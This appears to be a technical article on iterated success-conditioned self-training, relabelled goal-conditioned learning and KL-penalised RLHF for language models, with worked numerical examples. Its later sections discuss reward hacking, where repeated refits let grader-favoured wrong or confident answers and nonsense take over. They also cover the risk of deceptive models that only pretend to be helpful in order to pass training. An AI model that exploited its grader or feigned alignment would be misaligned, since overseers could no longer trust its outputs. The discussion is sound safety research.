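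The commuter needed many refits because the torn diary reflected lucky clear roads, which no policy could reproduce. A record of successful solutions contains no such luck, because the model chose every token in it. The KL divergence of the correct solutions from the model's ordinary ones is log 5, so by Dayan and Hinton's bound, a single exact refit must raise the success rate by a factor of at least 5, from 20% to 100%.

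This result covers only training prompts on which the model already has some chance of success. A model could achieve it by memorizing one correct solution per prompt, which would be useless for new questions. If the chance of success is zero, the model has no correct answers to imitate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that refining the algorithm cannot help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

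Further rounds are useful because the fit is imperfect, samples are limited and skills carry over between prompts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions. With 32 attempts at each, it solves about 275. If fine-tuning on these solutions raises its chance on every question to 5%, it will solve about 806 with another 32 attempts at each. The original model would have solved only about 474 with all 64 attempts.

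Singh and colleagues tested this by collecting three times as many solutions from the original model and fine-tuning once. Accuracy on MATH reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three rounds. Some of this small difference may be noise. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000.

### Graders and tools that bring back chance

If the grader makes random errors, the reward again depends on chance. Suppose a second language model grades the answers and passes 90% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones. A model that starts out correct 20% of the time is correct 69% of the time after one exact refit, 95% after two and 99.5% after three. Each refit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, just as the commuter's refits multiplied the odds of taking the side streets by three.

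Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers, one that always gives a reward and one that gives a reward half the time. A learner that starts out choosing evenly and imitates its successes will pull the better lever two thirds of the time. With their importance weights, the learner learns to always pull the better lever without collecting new data.

Repetition corrects random errors only if the grader passes correct answers more often than any other kind. Suppose it passes 90% of correct answers but 95% of wrong answers written in a confident style. The ratio of these wrong answers to correct ones then grows by about 6% per round, so they eventually replace the correct ones, because repeated training maximizes the pass rate rather than correctness.

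Tools also introduce chance. A model that searches the web or runs commands receives text it did not write, such as search results and error messages. In its successful records, servers respond and pages load more often than usual. Fine-tuning should therefore train the model to predict only the tokens it wrote. If it were also trained to predict the tools' replies, it would learn to predict successful replies more often than they occur. Even with this precaution, successful records may contain few examples of recovering from an error, just as the commuter's on-time mornings contained little about what to do when a train was cancelled.

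### Which questions count most

Maximizing the success rate is the same as maximizing its logarithm when there is only one question, but maximizing the averages of the two can conflict when there are several. Suppose a model could either answer one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10%, or answer each correctly 45% of the time. The first option has the higher average success rate, 50% against 45%, but the second has the higher average logarithm, −0.80 against −1.20, because the logarithm falls steeply as a success rate approaches zero.

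How a developer combines the samples determines which average the training raises. If all the correct solutions go into one pool, easy questions contribute more solutions than hard ones, and the first step of the fit raises the average success rate. If the developer first averages over each question's correct solutions, that step instead raises the average logarithm of the success rate, as explained earlier.

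Davis and Recht show that many training methods maximize the average of some increasing function of the success rate p. For REINFORCE the function is p itself, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. The slope of each function is the weight it gives to a small improvement on a question. The table gives these weights, with GRPO in its idealized form. Only the ratios within a column matter.

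| Success rate on the question | REINFORCE | GRPO | Average over correct samples, 8 attempts | Exact logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With only eight attempts, the weight on the hardest question is far below 100, because usually all eight fail and the question contributes nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* works out the effect exactly from the series

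log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Averaging over the correct samples among N attempts follows the slope of the first N terms. With one attempt, this is the ordinary success rate, and with more attempts it approaches the logarithm. Extra samples therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise. *ANCORA* (2026) uses a weighting of this kind, in which a single success among eight attempts counts eight times as much as it would under REINFORCE.

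ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem is a compromise between the two averages. With 32 attempts per problem, the limit typically affects only problems that the model solves more than about 31% of the time. It stops the easiest problems from dominating but doesn't increase the weight of a problem with a 1% success rate relative to one with a 10% success rate.

Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats it as the principled choice whenever the outcome is either right or wrong. In its experiments, training with this weighting did better than GRPO on every model and task tested, and made the models up to 20 times as efficient at solving problems through repeated attempts. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. They point out that a sufficiently flexible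 model would answer every question correctly under all of them, and expect the best choice to vary by task. The experiments suggest that the choice matters in practice, which is consistent with Davis and Recht's argument because real models cannot answer every question and have to improve on some before others.

### Learning from failures as well

Success conditioning discards every wrong answer, while policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also use wrong answers, making them less probable. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

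| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT takes several training steps on each batch. RAFT++ adds importance weights and limits how much they can change the policy. On the Qwen model, this closed nearly all of the gap between RAFT and GRPO while training only on correct answers. Importance weights without the limit gave worse results than plain RAFT.

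Training on wrong answers can even do harm. In these experiments, REINFORCE gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers to a question were wrong, it made all four less probable without indicating what to write instead. GRPO gives all four a weight of zero in that case, so the question doesn't affect training. Xiong and colleagues found that ignoring such questions accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops questions whose answers are all wrong or all correct, and it performed about as well as GRPO.

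They also found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the step that gives GRPO its arcsine objective, made little difference. With four answers per question, it could hardly have made a large one, because the standard deviation takes only two values among groups with both correct and wrong answers, and one is just 15% larger than the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether giving hard questions much more weight would help when there are many attempts at each.

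Failures seem to become more useful later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to its answers quickly becoming less random, which left it less to explore. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives another reason. Training only on successes keeps a model close to the policy that produced them, so it can improve only so much before it needs new samples. A method that also makes failures less likely can go further on the same data, but becomes unstable if it goes too far.

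Reweighting the successes can recover some of the same information. Qin and Springenberg tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated solutions. With reweighting, the model scored the 66.7% on the AIME 2024 exam mentioned earlier, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference amounts to three of them. Xiong and colleagues left the exam out of their comparison because its results were too noisy. Qin and Springenberg also could not see the probabilities of the Google model that produced the solutions, so they used the starting model's probabilities instead.

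### Ten rounds of cleaning up files

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, and ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) ran up to ten rounds on a task in which a seven-billion-parameter model writes scripts to clean up a computer's files. An attempt succeeds if it removes at least 5% of the disposable files, leaves the protected files alone and keeps the system usable. Each round trains a small set of weights added to the original model, using up to three recent collections of successes and 500 fixed examples. A run ends early if the model produces too few successes to train on.

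With ordinary fine-tuning, all three runs ended between the sixth and eighth rounds. By the sixth, the model succeeded on only 3.2% of the test items, even though it had trained only on verified successes and the fixed examples. An exact refit cannot cause such a decline, so the cause must be the samples or the fit.

Changing how the model is fitted made a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability under the model. At a probability of 10%, the push towards the token shrinks from 0.90 to 0.09. This method did well in the early rounds but had fallen to 22.2% by the sixth. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a penalty to this weighting for moving away from the original model. The combination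 reached 61.5% in the sixth round and 92.3% in the tenth. Without the weighting, ordinary fine-tuning with the same penalty scored only 3.0% in the sixth round.

Ng and Dodgson then trained new models on the data that the Dynamic Fine-Tuning runs had collected by the sixth round, to separate the effect of the data from that of the fit. The anchored method reached 66.8% and even ordinary fine-tuning reached 54.2%, compared with 22.2% for the models that Dynamic Fine-Tuning had produced from the same data. A weak model can therefore produce useful data, and a low score doesn't show that there is nothing more to learn from its correct answers.

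The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, with three starting datasets, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. It does show that repeated training can collapse even when every example is checked.

### Fewer kinds of solution

An exact refit would leave a model's correct solutions as varied as before, because it divides the probability of each one by the same number. If the model uses algebra twice as often as geometry among its correct solutions, it will still do so afterwards. In practice, a small sample can miss a rare method by chance, and a network that raises the probability of a few sampled solutions may lower that of other correct ones.

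The average success rate can rise despite this loss. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 questions. With 32 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve nearly all of them. If training raises the chance to 90% on half the questions and lowers it to zero on the rest, the average success rate more than doubles, to 45%. But the model now solves only 50 questions with 32 attempts at each.

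For this reason, researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved the largest PaLM 2 model at every k they tested, usually most at k = 1. A few rounds therefore need not reduce what a model can solve with many attempts. Maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate across questions should also help, because it heavily penalizes success rates near zero. If p is the success rate on a question, the slope of log p equals the slope of pass@1 plus half the slope of pass@2, a third of the slope of pass@3 and so on, so this objective directly favors improvement at every k.

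Pass@k does not measure how many different correct solutions a model has. One file-cleanup run switched to the anchored method in the sixth round. Its successes on 200 test items rose from 80 to 187 in a single round, while its number of different scripts fell from 190 to 22. In a run that used the anchored method throughout, the model was down to nine different scripts by the eighth round. Other runs at that stage still produced nearly 180, so Ng and Dodgson found no fixed relation between success and variety. This task may require only a narrow set of scripts, but a model with only a few has fewer alternatives if the task changes.

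### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that tests only the final answer also passes solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning and the answer separately, although the reward it studies depends only on the answer. It argues that such a reward can still favour correct reasoning, which is plausible because sound reasoning usually leads to the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

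For example, suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts at a question. It gets the right answer in 95% of those attempts and in 10% of the rest. Sound reasoning then accounts for 80% of the solutions that pass, so an exact refit to those solutions would raise its share from 30% to 80%. After that, every solution the model writes for that question would pass, including the unsound ones, so a second round would change nothing.

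New questions can restart the improvement. A mistake that happened to give the right answer to one question will probably give the wrong answer to the next, so checking the answers can again filter out unsound reasoning. This is a reason to use different questions in each round, or at least a large and varied set.

The problem is worse on hard questions. If the model reasons soundly 1% of the time and the other figures stay the same, sound reasoning accounts for 9% of the solutions that pass. A training method that gives extra weight to questions with low success rates therefore also gives extra weight to lucky guesses. Guesses succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

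Showing the model the correct answer in advance, as STaR did for difficult questions, can also produce solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning, because the model can finish with the given answer even if its steps don't support it. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, it produced many more such solutions, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

A better checker changes what the model learns. If the checker also examined the steps and passed only 1% of unsound solutions instead of 10%, sound reasoning would make up 98% of the passing solutions in the first example and 49% on the hard question. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions usually does less damage than passing unsound ones. If the stricter checker also rejected half of the sound solutions at random, their share in the first example would still be 95%, though the model would need about twice as many attempts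 to collect the same amount of data. But if the checker always rejected a particular sound method, for example because it did not recognize an unusual but correct form of the answer, training would remove that method from the model.

Even a perfectly reliable checker can set the wrong standard. In the file-cleanup task, removing 5% of the disposable files was enough to pass. In the sixth round, the anchored method succeeded on 61.5% of the test items but removed only 18.2% of the disposable files on average. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same penalty and data succeeded on 38.5% of the items but removed 26.3% of the files. Someone who wanted a clean disk might prefer the second model, but the yes-or-no test gives no extra reward for removing more than 5%.

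Many tasks have no exact check, so developers train a model to grade the answers. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied why this can work better than fitting a policy directly to human preferences. Their best-supported explanation applies when judging an answer is easier than writing one. Developers can then train a fairly simple grader on the preference data and consider only policies that do best under some simple grader, which takes less data. The advantage depends on the grader correctly judging the answers the policy writes as it changes. As training makes those answers less like the ones the grader learned from, the grader may make more errors, and any kind of wrong answer it passes too often will become more frequent with every round.

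## Policies that are told which outcome to reach

Success conditioning discards every attempt that fails the test, but another family of methods keeps them all. An attempt that missed its target can still serve as an example of how to reach the outcome it did reach.

To learn from such examples, the policy needs an extra input, a command that specifies the outcome to reach. With g as the goal in the command, the policy is written π(a|s,g). After each run, the learner replaces the command with the outcome that the run achieved, a step called relabelling. It then fits the policy to the relabelled runs by maximum likelihood and starts the next round.

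### Every run succeeds at something

In 2019 Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, which takes the desired outcome as an input and predicts the action, whereas many methods predict rewards from actions. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a practical version. Each command combines a goal, such as a state or a return, with the number of steps allowed to reach it. Any unbroken stretch of a run provides a training example, because its first action shows what to do when told to get from the first state to the last in that many steps. A run of ten steps contains 55 such stretches, all usable even if the agent failed to follow its original command.

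Goal-conditioned supervised learning, from Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, is a simpler version of upside-down reinforcement learning in which every goal is a state and the number of steps is fixed. Online decision transformers, from Zheng and colleagues (2022), use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the recent states and the return still to be collected. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, show that all three methods are, after some simplification, versions of one update. They also note that the methods have done well on video games and simulated robots.

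### A commuter with two destinations

Suppose the commuter now works at two sites, and a coin toss each morning decides whether to go to the office or the warehouse. Bus 1 goes to the office on 60% of mornings and to the warehouse on 40%. Bus 2 does the reverse. The best policy is to take bus 1 for the office and bus 2 for the warehouse, which reaches the right site 60% of the time.

Suppose the commuter already follows this policy. In 100 typical mornings, the 50 rides on bus 1 end at the office 30 times, and the 50 rides on bus 2 end there 20 times. Relabelling labels all 50 of these mornings "office", whatever the commuter's goal was. The refitted policy therefore takes bus 1 only 60% of the time when the goal is the office. Even though the refit is exact, it lowers the success rate from the best possible 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

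These numbers come from an example by Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. In their simulation, which used 10,000 runs per round, the success rate also fell when learning began at the best policy. More rounds don't help, because the commuter still takes each bus on half of all mornings and the next refit gives 60% again. Despite the word "diverge" in the title, the policy in this example settles on the wrong choice after a single round.

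The table shows what happens if the right bus is more or less reliable.

| Right bus reaches the site | Best success rate | Success rate after relabelled refits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If α is the reliability of the right bus, the loss is (1 − α)(2α − 1), which is largest at α = 75%. The loss is zero at 50%, because the choice of bus makes no difference, and at 100%, because every morning that ended at the office involved the right bus.

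### What the proof of improvement now compares

With a single fixed test of success, a refit multiplies the policy's own action probabilities by Q/V. With relabelling, Štrupl and colleagues show that the update is

π′(a|s,g) ∝ π_A(a|s) · Q_A(s,a,g).

Here π_A is the average policy, which mixes the behaviour under all the commands the learner issued. Q_A is the probability of ending at g after action a, averaged over the same mixture.

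For a single decision, this is exact success conditioning applied to the average policy. Dayan and Hinton's bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the new policy, when told to reach g, does so at least as often as the average policy did. In the example, the new policy's 52% satisfies the bound because the average policy reaches the office half the time, even though the old policy reached it 60% of the time when told to go there. Each round also starts again from the average policy, so gains do not build up as they do in the convergence theorems for a fixed test.

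Longer runs add another difficulty, because the later actions were also chosen for some other goal. Suppose the commuter has to change buses. An early choice that leads towards the office can look useless if the commuter usually went on to the warehouse from there. Russo points out that when the data come from a mixture of policies, the state may have to include the history of the run. Relabelling deletes the command that the policy was following, which is an important part of that history.

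Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues proved that goal-conditioned supervised learning raises a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. But a lower bound can rise while the probability falls, unless the two are equal at the old policy. Štrupl and colleagues noted in 2025 that there are only limited guarantees of how close the bound is to the probability.

The bus example is an instance of a general result. In 2022, Štrupl and colleagues proved that the policies cannot approach the best one if, one step before the end, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching each goal. With the 60% buses, relabelling can raise the odds of taking the right bus to at most 1.5 times the average policy's odds. For the commuter to take bus 1 on 99% of office mornings, the average policy would have to take it on 98.5% of all mornings. Taking bus 2 on 99% of warehouse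 mornings would require the same share for bus 2, so no policy can do both.

Refitting can make a policy ignore a rare command. Suppose the commuter has to go to the office on 90% of mornings and starts with the best policy. In 100 mornings, 42 rides end at the warehouse, and 36 of them are rides on bus 1 that were meant for the office. So after one refit, the commuter takes bus 2 on only 14% of warehouse mornings. With further refits that share tends to zero, and the policy ends up always taking bus 1, whatever the command. With these two buses, this happens whenever the share of mornings with the more common command exceeds the reliability of the right bus.

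### Separating the commands again

The simplest remedy is to keep only the runs in which the policy carried out its command. Štrupl and colleagues show that this turns the method back into reward-weighted regression, with the command as part of the state, so the policy converges to the best one. This agrees with an earlier result that success conditioning improves a policy when there is a single goal, which Russo credits to Eysenbach and colleagues in *Imitating past successes can be very suboptimal* (2022).

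If the commuter starts by choosing buses at random, one refit on the filtered mornings gives a success rate of 52%, the same as relabelling. But each further refit multiplies the odds of the right bus by 1.5, and after ten refits the success rate is 59.7%. Filtering wastes data, though, because it discards half of the first mornings and every stretch within a run that reached some other goal. With many possible goals, an untrained policy might almost never reach the one it was given.

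Weights can correct the mixture without discarding so much. For a single decision, one multiplies each relabelled example by

π(a|s,g) / π_A(a|s),

the probability of the action under the new label divided by its probability under the average policy. In the example that started from the best policy, this gives each bus 1 ride to the office a weight of 2 and each bus 2 ride a weight of 0, so the policy stays optimal. If the commuter takes the right bus 60% of the time, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. The 30 and 20 rides to the office then count as 36 and 16, and the next policy takes bus 1 on 69% of office mornings, exactly as with filtering.

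These are the same importance weights that Le Roux used to reuse old runs, and they have the same weakness. In a longer run, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the actions up to the goal, because the policy also chose the later actions under another command. If ten actions in a row are each twice as likely under the new label, that one run gets a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the fit.

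The choice of commands also affects how well the method works. The practical version from 2019 stores past runs and takes its commands from those with the highest returns. Štrupl and colleagues describe a case in which this helps. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and examples always extend to the end of the run, the store gradually fills with runs that were commanded to earn 1 and did. The method has then unintentionally become reward-weighted regression. Taking commands from the highest returns can hurt if such returns are rare even under the best policy and attempts to get them often end badly. The learner is then repeatedly commanded to earn a return it can seldom achieve, instead of a moderate one that would give a better average.

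### Environments with little chance

Relabelling is harmless in a deterministic environment, because actions that once reached the goal in the required number of steps will always do so again from the same state, whatever the policy was trying to do at the time. Štrupl and colleagues prove that, with exact averages and a starting policy that gives every action some chance of being taken, a single refit produces a policy that carries out every achievable command it can face. This is also why one exact refit was enough for language models.

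Most real environments involve some chance, so the 2025 paper examines nearly deterministic environments. After any fixed number of rounds, the probability of carrying out the command approaches the best possible value as the randomness in the dynamics shrinks to zero.

The policy itself can still change abruptly if two actions are equally good, because a tiny change in the dynamics can shift most of the probability from one to the other. Štrupl and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the best actions and prove that this total changes smoothly near a deterministic environment.

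In environments that are not deterministic, even the success rate can jump. Suppose a third of the commuter's commands are for the airport, which neither bus serves. With no examples to learn from, the commuter chooses at random on those mornings. If bus 1 then goes to the airport once in a billion mornings, an exact refit to those rare trips makes the commuter take bus 1 whenever the command is "airport". This raises bus 1's share of all mornings from a half to two thirds, and at the next refit the commuter takes bus 2 on only 43% of warehouse mornings, down from 60%. The change in bus 1's overall share would hardly matter if, apart from such rare events, the buses always reached their usual sites.

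Smooth behaviour after a fixed number of rounds does not determine what happens in the long run. Nobody has proved that the policies converge in general, so Štrupl and colleagues study every policy that the sequence keeps returning to. They prove that these policies are close to optimal in nearly deterministic environments if runs can start from every relevant combination of state and command, or if each such combination has only one best action. They prove the same result without either condition for a version that mixes a little random choice into every refit. This mixing resembles the bonus for variety in online decision transformers.

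The proof follows the total probability x of the best actions. In every round, the new value is at least x/(x + γ), where γ is small if chance is rare, so repeated rounds bring x to at least about 1 − γ. For the two buses,

γ = p / [(1 − 2p) · c],

where p is the probability that a bus goes to the wrong site and c is the share of mornings with the rarer command. If p is 1% and the commands are equally common, the bound guarantees the right bus on 98.0% of mornings, and the true figure is 99%. If only 10% of the commands are for the warehouse, the bound falls to 89.8%, and the commuter eventually takes the right bus on 90.9% of warehouse mornings. The starting policy does not affect the bound.

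The bound is much weaker for longer tasks. With ten steps and 100 equally likely starting combinations of state and command, it guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one transition in 55,000 goes astray. Štrupl and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds loosen as tasks grow and attribute this to a crude step in the proof.

The simulations suggest that stopping early can give a better policy. In a random walk among three positions, with up to one transition in eight going wrong, the success rate rose sharply in the first few rounds and then slowly declined. With more randomness in the environment, further rounds made the policy worse. Exact refits never make the policy worse when the test of success is fixed.

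### Labels that leave out luck

Even a policy that follows its command as well as possible can do badly if the outcome it is told to reach depends on luck. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a one-in-three chance of 2, a policy told to earn 2 has to gamble and averages only 2/3, less than the 1 it would earn if told to earn 1.

Schmidhuber recognized the problem in 2019. According to Štrupl and colleagues, the original proposal relabelled with achieved outcomes only in deterministic environments, and suggested using expected returns in others. Every gamble would then be labelled 2/3, including the ones that won, and every sure thing 1. A policy told to reach the highest label in the record, 1, would take the sure thing and receive a return of 1. Average labels would also separate the safe action from the losing gamble in the problem that Paster and colleagues constructed.

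More generally, a label is free of luck if knowing it does not change the dynamics:

p(s′|s,a,label) = p(s′|s,a).

If such a label also gives no information about the starting state, runs with that label differ from other runs only in their actions. A policy that copies those actions in the real environment then reproduces the runs, so their average return accurately predicts the policy's average return. The label "reached the office" does not qualify, because bus 1 goes to the office on 60% of all mornings but on every morning with that label.

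Paster and colleagues looked for a version of the decision transformer that would work despite chance. Yang and colleagues' *Dichotomy of Control*, subtitled "Separating what you can control from what you cannot", has the same aim. A single run doesn't provide enough information about the environment to make this separation, because one winning gamble looks just like a reliable way of earning 2. The learner needs many runs from similar situations or a model of what usually follows each action.

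The learner also needs information about what the policy could observe, and when. If a screen at the stop shows where each bus is going that morning, the destination is no longer a matter of luck when the commuter chooses, and a good label should take the screen into account. If the screen is inside the bus, the commuter sees it too late to use it in choosing.

Average labels also require the estimation that command-based methods were designed to avoid. The labels are now Q-values, which a learner can overestimate, as in maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. They also depend on the policy's later choices, so when those choices improve, the labels on old runs become too low and the learner has to estimate them again.

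## Conditioning once and conditioning repeatedly

A policy that takes a desired outcome as a command is a kind of predictor, because it has learned which actions came before that outcome in its record. A language model fresh from its initial training also predicts text that people have written. It is less clear what such a model becomes after several rounds of writing answers, dropping the failures and refitting to the rest. One view is that it still predicts its original data, on the condition that the text succeeds, and the other is that it has become an optimizer that produces whatever scores best. The difference matters for safety because an optimizer may exploit any flaw in the scoring, while a predictor of human text should mostly write what humans would.

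### How far one round can go

One exact refit can raise an action's probability by only a limited amount, and the same is true of whole trajectories. An exact round of success conditioning can multiply a trajectory's probability by at most 1/P(success).

For a language model, this limit applies to the refitted policy itself, because the model chooses every token. When chance also affects what happens, this limit applies to the filtered record, and only the limit for single actions applies to the refitted policy.

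The limit is loose when success is rare, which is also when a passing answer is most likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of wrong answers among those that pass as (1 − α) · ε / ρ, where α is the model's true success rate, ε is the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer, and ρ is the overall pass rate. If ε is 0.5% and half of all attempts pass, about one passing answer in 200 is wrong. If only 1% pass, about half of the passing answers are wrong, and one round can make those wrong answers up to 100 times as likely.

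### What repetition adds

With an exact yes-or-no check on text, a second exact round changes nothing, so the limit for one round is also the limit for a hundred. Graded answers are different. Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways. The better answer has a grade of 0.9 and a starting probability of 10%, and the other has a grade of 0.6 and a starting probability of 90%. Each reward-weighted round multiplies an answer's probability by its grade and rescales, so after k rounds the probability is proportional to

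starting probability × gradeᵏ.

A grade of 0.9 has the same effect as a 90% chance of passing a random check. The model after k rounds is therefore the original model conditioned on passing k independent checks. The table shows how improbable passing all k checks becomes, and how much conditioning on it could raise the probability of an answer that always passes.

| Rounds | Probability of better answer | Chance that the original passes every check | Largest possible increase for any answer |
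|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 63% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 46% | 13% | 7.7 times |
| 10 | 87% | 4% | 25 times |
| 20 | 99.7% | 1.2% | 82 times |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.0003% | 376,000 times |

Suppose the model also writes a piece of nonsense once in a million attempts, and the grader always gives it full marks. After 20 rounds the nonsense makes up less than one answer in 10,000, so a tester would probably never see it. Its share rises to 0.2% after 50 rounds, 27% after 100 and 99% after 150. Russo describes a single exact update as conservative, but many such updates can still change a model greatly.

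Almost any refitted model is the original model under some condition, so it is more useful to ask how improbable that condition has become. If a new model q makes no output more than M times as likely as the original model p did, one can reproduce q's output distribution exactly by running p and keeping each output x with probability q(x)/(M · p(x)). On average, one in M outputs passes this check.

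### A starting point that stays fixed

The limits in the table grow because each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually keeps one fixed model, π₀, as its reference. Developers train a grader on people's preferences, then look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the grade and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the solution is

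π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that makes the KL term zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole runs of an agent. The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

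With a β of 0.1, the posterior assigns the better of the two graded answers a probability of 69%, and further training towards the same objective does not change that. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the better answer, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because maximizing reward alone leaves no probability for second-best text.

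If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the exponential weights multiply. In a one-step problem, where a whole answer counts as one action, k rounds at temperature η give

πₖ(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x)/η).

This is the posterior that a fixed reference would give at temperature η/k. At η = 0.1, the better answer has a probability of 69% after one round, 98% after two and 99.9% after three. Repetition therefore removes the starting model's influence, even though every round includes a penalty of the same strength. Reward weighting follows the same rule with log r in place of r and a temperature of 1, so 20 rounds in the table are equivalent to a single penalized fit to the logarithm of the grade at β = 0.05.

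*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for a process that nobody designed as training. People who use image generators often get several images for a prompt and share the one they like best, and later generators train on the shared images. Suppose a user chooses among K images with probabilities proportional to exp(r). If K is very large, t generations give the same result as one RLHF fit with β = 1/t. With a smaller K, one generation can make an image at most K times as likely. In the long run, the generator produces only the images with the highest reward, in the same proportions as the first generator did.

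Putting original data back into each generation's training set permanently limits how common any image can become. Suppose a fifth of the training data consists of images users chose from sets of four, and the rest comes from the original source. Ferbach and colleagues' update then implies that no image ever becomes more than four times as common as it was at the start.

ReST-EM restarts each fit from the original weights. This is a weaker safeguard, because it limits how far the model moves only if training stops before the model fully fits the data.

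### The case for a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors to get useful work from them safely. It starts from the claim that a model trained to predict text needs some model of the world that produced the text. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that prompt had really appeared. A careful user can choose conditions under which the likely author is capable and harmless, such as a human researcher writing up a result.

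They add that prediction is a simple goal for a model that already knows a lot about the world, much simpler than satisfying human preferences. Training on prediction is therefore less likely to produce a deceptive model, one that pursues some other goal and predicts well only to get through training.

Fine-tuning is another way to condition a network. Korbak and colleagues showed that fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, and keeping only successes is an even simpler update. If the network learns only this update, it remains a predictor, and the reasons for trusting the original network still apply.

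As applied to RLHF, Hubinger and colleagues call this last premise the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and consider it plausible but uncertain. One difficulty is that a reward does not determine which condition the model learns. Training for helpfulness could produce a prediction of a helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, either of which would score well.

They are also wary of fine-tuning a model on its own high-scoring outputs, which they regard as essentially the same as reinforcement learning. No natural source of text corresponds to the selected outputs, and a model trained on its own writing is more likely to start predicting AIs instead of humans. Their paper therefore gives little support to the view that filtered self-training is safe just because it uses the same loss function as prediction.

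Even if every fit were exact, the argument would weaken as the condition became less probable. The training data contain little evidence about outputs to which the predictor gives a one-in-a-million probability, so many of those probabilities may be errors, and the nonsense answer's could be one of them. After 150 rounds, the model writes almost nothing but that answer. It is still the original model conditioned on 150 passes, but its output no longer resembles what a person would have written.

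### The case for an optimizer

The opposing argument starts from the fact that each round selects outputs by their results. The first step of each refit is the same as a REINFORCE step, except in size. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this to training sets that include successes from earlier models, if importance weights correct for their source. When rewards are graded or depend on chance, repeated exact rounds also approach the highest expected reward available, which is what reinforcement learning aims for. If the danger is that a policy scores extremely well on an imperfect measure, training it by imitation does not reduce that danger.

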